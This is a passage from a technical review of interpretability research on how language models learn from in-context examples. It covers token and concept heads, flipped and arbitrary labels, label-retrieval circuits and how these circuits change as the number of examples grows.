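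They then gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a parallel list to continue. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2 7B, removing the top token heads made the model fail at copying nonsense tokens but didn't impair translation, synonyms or antonyms. Removing the top concept heads damaged those three tasks but not nonsense copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it can copy them by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a passage of prose it was given to copy. For example, it kept the sense of a sentence about a poet's "fiery orb" but changed the order of its phrases.

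Each ablation impairs the task that the other leaves intact, so the result can't be explained just by one set of heads being more important in general or one task being more fragile. Results were similar in Llama 2 7B, one of the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, and Llama-3-8B, one of Crosbie and Shutova's two models, so the finding covers a model from each side of the dispute. OLMo-2-7B also behaved similarly, but the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

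However, these heads and prompts differ somewhat from the ones in dispute. In Llama 2 7B, the token-copying score correlates with a prefix-matching score at 0.63, so the two scores would select similar but not identical sets of heads. The separation is also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with translation too. Continuing a parallel list is closer to copying than answering a benchmark question is, because the prompt supplies every word the model has to translate.

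The two main studies may therefore disagree because of task type, which is a well-supported conjecture, or because of overlap, for which there is good evidence from other models. Both could be true. Running ablation with exclusion in Llama-3-8B on Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, from the letter patterns through to SUBJ and RTE, would separate the two explanations. The rerun by Doan and colleagues used only pattern tasks and did not spare FV heads, while the 2026 preprint used exclusion but left out the patterns.

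## What changes when labels have meanings

Replacing "positive" and "negative" with "Foo" and "Bar" made Llama-3-8B far more dependent on its induction heads when it classified film reviews. This is probably because the model already associates the original labels with what reviews say. Complaints about films often occur near the word "negative" in its training text, so it can label a complaint correctly without checking how the prompt labels earlier complaints. Nothing in its training connects complaints with "Bar", so it has to learn that pairing from the examples.

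Researchers choose arbitrary labels because a model that does better than chance with them must have used the examples. But real few-shot prompts nearly always have meaningful labels, so these experiments remove information that a model normally has.

### Random labels and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that models may rely very little on correct pairings of text and label in their examples. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 benchmark datasets, with sixteen examples per prompt, and replaced each example's label with a random one from the permitted labels. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. Replacing the permitted labels with random English words lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. So having the right label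 words in the prompt mattered more than matching each one to the right text.

Some results were exceptions to these averages. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentiment. Several models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the effect of correct labels depends on the set-up, including model size and the wordiness of the prompt template. Min and colleagues warned that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels than the benchmarks they tested did.

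Flipped labels test whether a model will follow a pairing of inputs and labels that contradicts what the labels mean, whereas random labels test whether it can do without the pairing. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive" in the examples but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. With sixteen examples per class, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. The accuracy of small models changed much less and often stayed above chance, and that of the largest GPT-3 model fell to chance but no further. Small models also lost more accuracy than large ones when the labels were replaced with "Foo" and "Bar". Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override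 the meaning of a label emerges with scale.

Later work suggests that word meaning has a lasting influence, but that small and large models differ less sharply. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with the original ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn flipped labels from examples, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Models built on attention improved most as the number of examples grew.

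Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures are more useful. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 per cent on SST-2 with correct labels and 47.4 per cent with flipped ones, so slightly more than half of its answers followed the flipped examples. On QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, only 28.4 per cent of its answers followed them.

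An accuracy near 50 per cent could mean that the model is no longer doing the task. It could also mean that the examples and the meanings of the label words favour opposite answers about equally. Telling these cases apart requires measuring each influence, and circuit analysis is needed to find which attention heads carry them.

### A circuit for arbitrary labels

Gao and Gao traced such a circuit in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Suppose the prompt is a list of film reviews in which complaints go with "bar" and praise goes with "foo", and the last line is a complaint without a label. In Qwen, the computation runs as follows:

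1. **Writer heads** store classes. About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label token back to the sentence before it, and add that sentence's class to the residual stream at the label token.
2. At the final arrow, other heads add the class of the last sentence. Two heads account for about 40 per cent of this effect.
3. **Reader heads** retrieve the label. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class at the arrow with the classes at the label tokens. They attend more to the labels whose class matches and copy the identity of those labels to the arrow.
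4. **Copier heads** in the last six layers, together with late MLPs, turn what the readers have collected into a higher probability for "bar".
5. **Brake heads**, about two dozen of them, lower the probability of whichever label came last in the prompt.

A separate signal, which depends on whether any label has appeared twice, controls how far the readers attend to the labels at all.

The third step helps explain how an induction head could choose between "Foo" and "Bar" in the pattern tasks, where both follow earlier colons. Gao and Gao describe readers as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. A reader can choose between the labels because their tokens also carry a class.

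An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token to determine where to attend, and it copies from value vectors. If class and label are separated as proposed, the class should act through the keys and the label's identity through the values. To test this, the researchers made two kinds of change to the prompts and then patched only the keys or only the values of the eight most selective readers. The table gives the resulting change in Qwen's margin, in nats.

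| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange "foo" and "bar" throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one example's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The pattern matches the prediction, though eight readers account for only part of either effect. Patching the values at the label tokens across all of layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect of the label exchange. In a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the readers respond to the sentence's class rather than its particular words.

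Ablation supports the roles assigned to the readers and the brakes. On prompts with twelve examples, removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, and left the model biased towards the most recent label. The evidence for individual writers is weaker, because removing six named writers did no more harm than removing six random heads. The claim about writers rests on patching, where the top twenty together accounted for 64 to 92 per cent of the effect.

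The copier step also varies between models. In Qwen and SmolLM3, part of the readers' effect on the answer passed through attention heads in the last layers. In Llama, blocking that path removed none of the effect, so its readers seem to influence the answer directly.

Even with arbitrary labels, the task depends on prior knowledge, because the model still has to recognize the class, such as a complaint. Gao and Gao found that models never learned to sort words by parity or by their third letter, however many examples they were given, and had no simple internal representation of these classes. When the researchers inserted a class signal by hand on parity prompts, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Examples can teach the model which label goes with a class, but apparently only if it can already tell the classes apart.

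### The same sentences with four kinds of label

To see whether the circuit still works with ordinary labels, Gao and Gao built a set of prompts in which only the two label words vary. There are four natural concepts: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, and good or bad implied sentiment. Each prompt has twelve examples and appears in four versions, which makes 384 prompts per model. For the first concept, the versions look like this:

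| Kind of label | The goat climbed onto the shed. | The soup needs more salt. |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | foo | bar |
| Rare word | zorp | quil |
| Natural | animal | food |
| Exchanged | food | animal |

At the final arrow, the researchers then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit and kept the late MLPs. They ran the full model on earlier tokens. The experiment therefore tests how the circuit retrieves a label, but does not test the first step, in which writer heads store the classes.

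Retrieval transferred when the labels were arbitrary. In Qwen, the circuit alone came within 0.05 nats of the full model's margin with symbols and exceeded it by 0.96 nats with rare words. Llama's margin fell by 0.58 nats with symbols and 0.11 with rare words, and SmolLM3's by 0.82 and 0.47. But random sets of the same number of heads lost more, 1.3 to 1.6 nats.

The earlier prompts already included topic, language, sentiment, and questions versus statements, so the move from surface regularities to natural concepts that the paper describes is smaller than it may sound. The result is good evidence that the circuit handles such classes with arbitrary labels, but weaker evidence about classes unlike those used to find the circuit.

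Natural labels made the margin about three times as large. In Qwen it rose to 5.40 nats, so the model gave the right word more than 200 times the probability of the other. When the labels were swapped, the margin for the label consistent with the examples was only 0.35 nats.

These two numbers allow a simple decomposition. Let R be the part of the margin that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meaning of the words. With natural labels both favour the same word, and with exchanged labels they favour opposite words:

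natural margin = R + P = 5.40

exchanged margin = R − P = 0.35

R is half the sum of the two margins, about 2.87 nats, and P is half their difference, about 2.52 nats. R and P were also similar in size in the other models.

With exchanged labels, the examples moved the answer by almost three nats, and the meaning of the label words moved it nearly as far in the other direction. The margin was therefore near zero even though the model used the examples. Krishna Kumar's figure of 47.4 per cent on SST-2 is consistent with a similar balance, although that experiment did not measure margins.

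The split may also explain why random labels reduce accuracy so little. When the example labels are random, R should average out to about zero, leaving P, which favours the right word by itself. Flipped labels instead make R oppose P. With symbols there is no P, so random labels should reduce the model to guessing. Gao and Gao did not test random labels, but this reasoning fits both Min and colleagues' benchmark results and their warning about synthetic tasks.

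R and P are averages over a pair of prompts, and one can calculate them for any model, whether or not it has two separate mechanisms. The examples also determine which words are candidates, so P is not simply what the model would answer without them. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), a preprint on base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, shows how strongly examples influence the candidates. Its prompts describe animals, as in "barks, fetches sticks", and ask for a label. When the labels in eight examples came from five nonsense words, those words together received 42 to 67 per cent of the probability on the next description of a dog, while "dog" received less than 0.2 per cent.

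Even in a choice between two labels, a label's meaning can support the right answer only to the extent that the examples have made that label available. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", Qwen3-8B ranked "cat" above "dog" for every description of a dog. When seven were labelled "cat" and one "dog", it got 42 per cent right.

Gao and Gao argue that the meaning-following part comes from outside the circuit. They note that removing the MLPs outside the late group reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with symbols. But both losses are about 70 per cent of Qwen's full margins (5.40 and 1.62), so this comparison alone is weak evidence for a separate route. A more informative result is that, in all three models, removing the late heads outside the circuit raised P by about 2 nats, so those heads normally reduce the influence of word meaning.

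### The balance in larger models

The same decomposition leads to a new interpretation of the finding that only large models follow flipped labels. Gao and Gao repeated the measurements in four sizes of Qwen3. All figures are in nats.

| Parameters | Natural margin | Exchanged margin | Follows the examples (R) | Follows word meaning (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
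| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the example-following part grows faster. The smallest model already has readers and brakes, so larger models may not need a new component to follow swapped labels. The ability can appear when R becomes larger than P. It would then be a matter of degree, which fits the later behavioural results better than a threshold does.

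Gao and Gao attribute much of the change to the heads that oppose word meaning, whose combined effect rises from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. But the combined effect of the readers also rises with each increase in model size, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats. With only four models from one family, we can't tell which of these changes matters more.

The crossover also occurs at a much smaller size than in the older models. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, only fell to chance with flipped labels, while Qwen3-8B favours the flipped label by about a nat. This may be due to newer training or to the tasks, since telling animals from food is easier than most of the benchmarks Wei and colleagues used.

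They also found that instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, R rose to 7.30 and P to 6.75. Both are about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, so their ratio hardly changed.

### The heads that arbitrary labels missed

The original circuit did much worse on natural and exchanged labels than on symbols. With only the circuit's heads working at the arrow, each model kept a quarter to a half of R. The researchers then removed the remaining heads one at a time on prompts with natural labels, to find which ones the circuit lacked.

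| Model | Share of R kept by the original heads | Heads added | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 110 | 189 of 1,152 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 44% | 15 | 122 of 576 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47% | 52 | 163 of 672 |

In Qwen, 73 of the added heads are in layers 16 to 27, and 37 are in the last eight layers, where a similar search with arbitrary labels had found no missing heads. Gao and Gao had predicted that the search would find at most ten in those last layers. Among the heads in layers 16 to 27, those with the largest effects put 40 to 70 per cent of their attention on labels matching the answer, as reader heads do. Most of the 37 late heads are copiers and brakes.

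The enlarged set restored R, the example-following part, in Qwen. R fell by only 0.16 nats, which could be due to chance, while a random set of the same size preserved none of it. SmolLM3 and Llama kept 81 and 86 per cent of R, but those results come from a gentler method that replaces the other heads with their average output. Under that method, Qwen's R was 0.97 nats too high and its P rose by 2.8. The 189 heads can therefore carry the influence of the examples, but they don't reproduce the full model's balance between examples and word meaning.

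On symbol prompts, the added heads attend in much the same way, but removing any one of them barely changes the answer. The researchers explain this by proposing that many heads can raise the probability of a familiar word such as "animal", while only a few can do so for an arbitrary token. A head may then attend to the right label in both cases but affect the answer only when the label is a word. This is plausible, though the attention patterns alone don't establish it.

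"Barely matter" also applies only to removing the heads one at a time. On the earlier symbol prompts, the circuit fell 0.28 nats short of the full model's margin without the 110 heads and exceeded it by 0.89 nats with them. As a group, the heads make a clear difference even with arbitrary labels, at least when most other heads are disabled.

The researchers found the right kind of mechanism using arbitrary labels, and the heads added later do jobs that the circuit already contained. But the original circuit was a badly incomplete list of the heads that do those jobs. The search with natural labels supplied 58 per cent of the final set in Qwen, 32 per cent in Llama and 12 per cent in SmolLM3, so there is no standard correction to apply. A head that seems unimportant with "foo" and "bar" may still help carry the answer when the labels are meaningful words.

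The main tests use two classes, short sentences, at most twelve examples and labels that are nearly all single tokens, so it is unknown how far this holds for longer and more varied prompts.

Results on real datasets support the same conclusion. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) used eight-shot prompts from seven benchmarks, including SST-2, SUBJ and RTE. Their main results are for Llama-3-8B. They scored heads for task recognition, which pushes the output towards the label words in general, and for task learning, which pushes it towards the right label over the others. Removing the top 3 per cent of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 to about 20 per cent. Removing task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, but most answers were still valid labels.

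The researchers then replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". Removing the task-learning heads still hurt performance about as much as before, but removing the task-recognition heads now had little effect. They attribute the drop in the task-recognition heads' effect to the new labels, since heads that promote "positive" and "negative" don't necessarily promote "0" and "1". An experiment that used only arbitrary labels could have missed heads that the model needs for the original task.

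Yang and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's result on film reviews (SST-2). Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlap strongly with task-recognition heads, which mattered less when the labels were arbitrary. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads did more harm when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar". But the two studies count answers differently. Crosbie and Shutova considered only the permitted labels, while Yang and colleagues let the model give any answer and found that removing induction heads hurt mainly by producing invalid ones. This difference would explain why the removal did so little harm in Crosbie and Shutova's study with the original SST-2 labels, but not why it did much more with "Foo" and "Bar", where the model still had to choose between two permitted answers. Some induction heads probably help with that choice too,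 as the readers in the circuit do.

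## How a circuit changes from one example to ten or more

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts with eight to twelve examples. The circuit that produces the answer with ten examples may differ from the one that produces it with one or two, where models are usually less accurate. As examples are added, the same attention heads could act more strongly (amplification), new heads could join them (recruitment), or the model could switch to a different method (replacement). Ranking heads by their effect at each shot count and patching activations from a ten-shot prompt into a one-shot prompt should give different results under these three hypotheses.

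| Hypothesis | Head rankings | Ten-shot activations in a one-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The order stays much the same while the effects grow | Patching the heads that led at one shot raises accuracy |
| Recruitment | Early leaders keep their effects, but newcomers reach the top ranks | Patching the early leaders helps only in part, because the newcomers are missing |
| Replacement | Early leaders lose their effects and other heads take over | Patching the early leaders does little, because they no longer carry the answer |

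Patching separates amplification from recruitment less cleanly than the table suggests. A head's output in a ten-shot prompt reflects the outputs of earlier heads, including any newly recruited ones. If copying that output into a one-shot prompt restores the answer, the later parts of the model can use it with one example, but the earlier parts may still be unable to produce it from one example.

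The boundary between the two hypotheses is also partly a matter of convention, because a head whose effect grows from 0.05 to 2 nats could count as either an amplified head or a new one.

### A three-stage circuit for abstract patterns

The most detailed evidence comes from a task without labels. Each example has three tokens, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). The model has to complete the last line:

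```
lamp^ox^lamp
seven^rent^seven
blue^mist^
```

The answer is "blue". If the examples followed ABB, it would be "mist". The tokens are random and no two examples share one, so the model can't use word meanings or find "blue" in a previous example. The prompt resembles a level-two letter pattern, except that the model has to copy a token from the unfinished line instead of choosing a label.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama-3-70B, which gets 95 per cent of the prompts right with two examples. (They are a different group from Yang, Cho and Inoue.) They describe a circuit with three stages:

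1. **Abstraction.** At the third token of each example, heads in early layers attend to the earlier token that matches it. They pass on that token's position within the example, so "lamp" and "seven" both receive something like "same as the first".
2. **Induction over variables.** At the end of the prompt, heads in middle layers attend to the third tokens of the examples and collect what the abstraction heads wrote there. This gives a prediction that the next token will also be "same as the first".
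3. **Retrieval.** Heads in later layers attend to the first token of the unfinished line, "blue", and copy it.

To find heads that carry the rule, the researchers built pairs of prompts with different rules but the same correct answer. In one pair, the ABA prompt has "lamp ox lamp" and ends in "blue mist", while the ABB prompt has "ox lamp lamp" and ends in "mist blue". The answer to both is "blue". Suppose they copy a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output carries only the answer token, the answer shouldn't change. If it carries the rule, the model should favour "mist", which is wrong in both original prompts.

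Retrieval heads require a different comparison, between two prompts that follow the same rule but have the two tokens in the last line swapped. The swap changes which token the model should copy, but not the role of that token.

A head's score is the resulting change in the logit difference, which is the new answer's logit (the model's raw output for that token) minus the old answer's. This difference is the same for the two answers' log-probabilities, so the score is in nats, like the margin.

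Attention patterns matched the three proposed roles. When the researchers removed the top-scoring heads of any stage, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell towards zero. In the control, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost every head to get the same result. The lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter, so removing random heads would have been a fairer comparison.

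The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads also retained some information about the particular tokens. The variables are therefore only approximately abstract.

Despite their name, the symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads by the usual score. Across the model's heads, the rule score correlates at only 0.13 with prefix matching on repeated random tokens, but at 0.82 with the FV score. Heads with high FV scores can therefore be central to a task even when its tokens are random, so artificial tokens alone don't make a task depend on ordinary induction heads. Part of the gap between the two correlations may come from the measurements, since the rule score and the FV score both come from patching on ABA and ABB prompts.

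### From one example to ten on the same patterns

Llama-3-70B is nearly perfect with two examples, which leaves little room to watch the circuit develop. The workshop paper *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) therefore followed it in three smaller models. With one example, Gemma 2-2B gets 17 per cent of ABA prompts and 57 per cent of ABB prompts right. Its accuracy reaches 93 per cent with four examples and 99 per cent with ten.

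In Gemma, the effects of individual heads grew by as much as eightfold between one and ten examples. The largest increases came between two and four examples, where accuracy also rose most steeply. No stage of the circuit appeared suddenly. The table shows scores for a leading symbolic induction head in each model, averaged over both rules.

| Model | Layer of the head | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
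| Gemma 2-2B | 14 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13 | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 20 | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |

Gemma and Llama behave as amplification predicts. Qwen's leading head has its largest effect with two examples and ends below its starting point.

Wessel also counted the heads that stayed among the top five, or the top ten, at all four shot counts:

| Model | Abstraction | Induction over variables | Retrieval |
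|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 3 of 5; 6 of 10 | 4 of 5; 6 of 10 | 3 of 5; 7 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3 of 5; 5 of 10 | 4 of 5; 6 of 10 | 4 of 5; 6 of 10 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1 of 5; 5 of 10 | 1 of 5; 4 of 10 | 3 of 5; 7 of 10 |

All of these are far above chance. Two random sets of five heads would share 0.12 heads on average in Gemma and even fewer in the other two models.

Wessel attributes the weak result in Qwen to reshuffling among the leading heads rather than to new heads. That fits the retrieval stage better than the induction stage, where six of the top ten places were taken by a different head at some point. The total effect of the induction stage also hardly grew. The scores of its top five heads sum to 4.3 nats with one example and 5.1 with ten, compared with 3.3 and 18.7 in Gemma. Single-head effects don't strictly add, but the contrast is large. In Qwen, the induction stage's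 effect seems to have moved between heads more than it grew, which is closer to partial replacement than to amplification.

Gemma also shows signs of recruitment. One abstraction head in layer 10 scored at most 0.14 with one example, but with ten it scored 1.72 and ranked third in its stage.

A check on letter-string analogies gives a clearer case. The model sees that "a b c" becomes "a b d" and has to transform "d e f" in the same way. The leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as for ABA and ABB, and their effects grew by factors of 5.1 and 1.6. But the effect of the head that led the abstraction stage at ten examples rose from 0.05 with one example to 0.59 with two and 2.39 with ten, which is hard to call amplification.

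Wessel computed the scores behind the growth figures only from pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. With one example, these pairs are a minority in Gemma, so the one-shot rankings describe cases in which the circuit already worked. The score also measures a head's effect on the final answer, so it would rise if later heads responded more strongly to the head's output, even if that output stayed the same.

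### Copying ten-shot activations into shorter prompts

The patching experiment avoids the first of these problems because it includes prompts the model gets wrong. Each one-shot prompt uses the last example of a ten-shot prompt with the same rule. The table gives percentage accuracy on one-shot ABA prompts after Wessel copied in activations from the ten-shot prompt.

| Heads patched | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
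|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 59.5 | 27.0 |
| Abstraction | 19.5 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| Symbolic induction | 70.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Symbolic induction, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0 | 83.0 | 56.0 |
| Retrieval | 67.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| All three stages | 87.5 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0 | 66.5 | 30.0 |

Patching all three stages raises Gemma's accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. Some of that increase is weak evidence of how the circuit develops, because the retrieval heads' output in the ten-shot prompt already contains the answer. Wessel argues that injecting the answer alone would have raised accuracy to the full ten-shot level of 99 per cent, so the shortfall shows that the rule computation matters too. But the patched heads may carry only part of the answer's logit, and injecting only part of it could leave the same shortfall.

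The patch from a prompt with different tokens is better evidence. That prompt contains neither "blue" nor "mist", so its symbolic induction heads can supply information about the rule but not the answer itself. The patch still more than triples Gemma's accuracy, and in Llama it works as well as the matched patch. This suggests that with one example, the later part of the circuit can already turn a rule into the right token but lacks a strong enough signal about which rule applies.

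In Gemma, replacing the abstraction heads' output barely improves one-shot performance. The one-shot prompt has only one example for these heads to write to, so improving that output can't make up for the nine missing examples. The same replacement helps a good deal in Llama and Qwen, so the stage that limits one-shot performance differs between models.

Wessel then patched activations into prompts with no examples, such as "blue^mist^" alone, which don't indicate a rule. The patch covered seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads of Gemma's 208 heads. Activations from an ABA prompt made the model answer "blue" 56 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent, and activations from an ABB prompt made it answer "mist" 73 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. Patching random heads had almost no effect. The connections that use the rule must therefore exist in the weights before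 the prompt supplies any example.

Evidence from function vectors supports the same conclusion. Wessel built a function vector from the ten-shot outputs of 29 heads and added it to the residual stream of prompts without examples, which raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 per cent. With the retrieval heads switched off, accuracy reached only 13 per cent. Removing the symbolic induction heads reduced accuracy much less, so the vector largely substitutes for their output, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the vector into an answer.

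However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result. With the vector at its natural strength, accuracy was 2 per cent. The experiment shows what the retrieval stage can do with an unusually strong signal, but the stage may behave differently in an ordinary prompt.

Amplification describes the later stages in Gemma and Llama well, but there is some recruitment in the abstraction stage, and the results for Qwen are less stable. Wessel notes that the method finds only heads that distinguish ABA from ABB and could miss heads that serve both, which may explain why patched accuracy stays below 99 per cent. The rules are very simple, and Wessel leaves open whether the result extends to richer reasoning. The letter-string check covers only Gemma and includes no patching between shot counts.

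### A gate that depends on repeated labels

Gao and Gao found a much sharper change in their sentence classification task with arbitrary labels. The models retrieve the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. The change depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice, so the models can still retrieve a label that occurs only once as long as other labels repeat.

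They separated repetition from the number of examples by comparing two versions of a four-example prompt. Both versions use the same sentences, but in one, two labels each appear twice, and in the other, all four labels are different. When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with any of the labels on only 10 per cent of prompts, which explains how retrieval can fall so far below chance.

Because a head's attention weights sum to one, a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. The reader heads then attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, a position known as an attention sink. In Qwen, the process that draws them away from it runs as follows:

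1. Sixteen heads in early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label, and so register a repetition.
2. Other heads, in layers 20 to 23, attend evenly to all the labels and carry this signal to the final arrow.
3. The signal lowers the readers' preference for the sink, which leaves more attention for the labels.

One reader in layer 29 put 91 per cent of its attention on the sink when the four labels were different and 21 per cent when they repeated. Removing the sixteen early heads raised its share for repeated labels to 40 per cent. The removal barely changed two other readers, so the early heads' signal reaches only some readers.

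The researchers also switched off the sixteen early heads and added the signal by hand to prompts in which no label repeated. The margin rose by 0.58 nats, and the same reader's attention to the sink fell from 91 to 37 per cent. Blocking the signal from twenty readers removed only a quarter to a third of its effect on the margin, so most of the effect passes through components that Gao and Gao have not identified. The early heads account for only about half of the signal's strength, and the source of the rest is unknown.

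Adding the signal had a similar effect in SmolLM3 and Llama-3.2-3B, but the researchers established only in Qwen that the early heads influence the answer through the gate. The threshold is also much softer in Llama, which gives a label on 67 per cent of prompts without repeats. Removing the sixteen Llama heads with the highest induction scores raises the margin by about a nat, because those heads help keep the readers attending to the sink. A head can therefore look harmful on a prompt for reasons related to repeated labels rather than its general usefulness.

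### How a threshold fits with gradual growth

A gate and gradual growth can occur in the same head, because the number of matching labels and the pull of the sink affect its attention separately. Gao and Gao describe a reader's attention with a formula that simplifies to:

attention to matching labels = nw / (nw + k + s).

Here n is the number of labels whose class matches the last sentence, w is the weight of each, k is the number of labels from other classes, each with a weight of one, and s is the combined weight of the sink and the rest of the prompt. Suppose that w is 4, and that opening the gate reduces s from 40 to 4. That tenfold reduction corresponds to about 2.3 nats, within the range of 1.75 to 3.65 that the researchers measured in three readers. With two classes of equal size, the formula gives:

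| Examples per class | Gate closed | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

With one example per class, no label repeats, so the gate is closed and the reader puts 0.09 of its attention on the matching label. With two per class, the gate opens and this share jumps to 0.57. It then rises slowly to 0.71 as more examples are added. The values of w and s used here are only illustrative, but retrieval accuracy also jumps from one to two examples per class and improves less after that.

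Measured attention also grows with the number of matching labels. In twelve-example prompts, Qwen's most selective readers put about 0.45 of their attention on matching labels when there were two, and 0.6 to 0.8 when there were six. The formula holds at a fixed prompt length but overestimates attention in longer prompts.

The same heads act as readers before and after the gate opens, so the result fits amplification with a threshold. Someone who compared only the heads' rankings might mistake it for recruitment, because a reader that attends to the sink contributes little to the answer and would rank low until a label repeated.

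Wessel's experiments showed no sudden onset, which is consistent with this. Their examples have no labels and share no tokens, so no label can repeat.

The gate is probably specific to tasks in which the model copies a label from the prompt. Models do well on country-to-capital prompts, even though every answer can be different. In a two-way classification prompt, some label must repeat by the third example. Comparing one shot with ten on film reviews therefore changes both the number of examples and whether a label repeats. Only a design with a fixed number of examples can separate the two.

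### Two-step recall with two and twenty examples

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses real words and facts. A prompt might read "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the answer is "Ottawa". The model has to get from Oshawa to Canada and from Canada to its capital, although the prompt never mentions a country. The researchers call the country the bridge. These are level-four prompts on the scale of realism, with an extra step.

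Researchers looked for heads in Gemma 2 27B that work out the bridge, here the country, by patching between prompts with different kinds of answer. They copied a head's output from a prompt asking for the calling code of a Canadian city's country into a prompt asking for the capital of an Italian city's country. If the output carries "Canada", the model should answer "Ottawa", which is the right answer to neither prompt.

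Patching one pair of heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. In one such experiment with twenty examples, the expected answer usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands before patching. Patching the pair moved it into the model's top ten at least 73 per cent of the time and into first place more than 40 per cent of the time.

The effect was weak with two examples. At about the 30th percentile of cases, ordered from least to most successful, the expected answer ranked around 1,000th with two examples and around 10th with twenty.

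Even with very few examples, the outputs of the two heads differed noticeably by country. So these heads carried information about the bridge before that information had much influence on the answer. This resembles Wessel's description of a circuit that exists before it works well, and it favours amplification over new heads suddenly appearing.

The evidence doesn't show which part of the model improves, though. More examples may strengthen the signal from these heads, or they may help later heads turn "Canada" into a capital. Copying the heads' output from a twenty-shot prompt into a two-shot prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Other heads could also matter more with two examples, even if the effect of the heads that are strong with twenty grows as examples are added.

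### Shot counts on standard benchmarks

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, directly compared different shot counts on 14 standard benchmarks, including BoolQ, RTE, WIC and WSC. They used OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Removing that many heads one at a time would have taken too long, so they estimated each head's importance from the gradient of the loss. Roughly, they multiplied the head's output by the rate at which the loss changes with that output and ignored the sign, so heads that harm the answer can rank as highly as heads that help.

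Bansal and colleagues then compared the rankings for zero, one and five examples. The average rank correlation over the 14 tasks was 0.39 between zero and one example, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five. They call this a non-trivial overlap.

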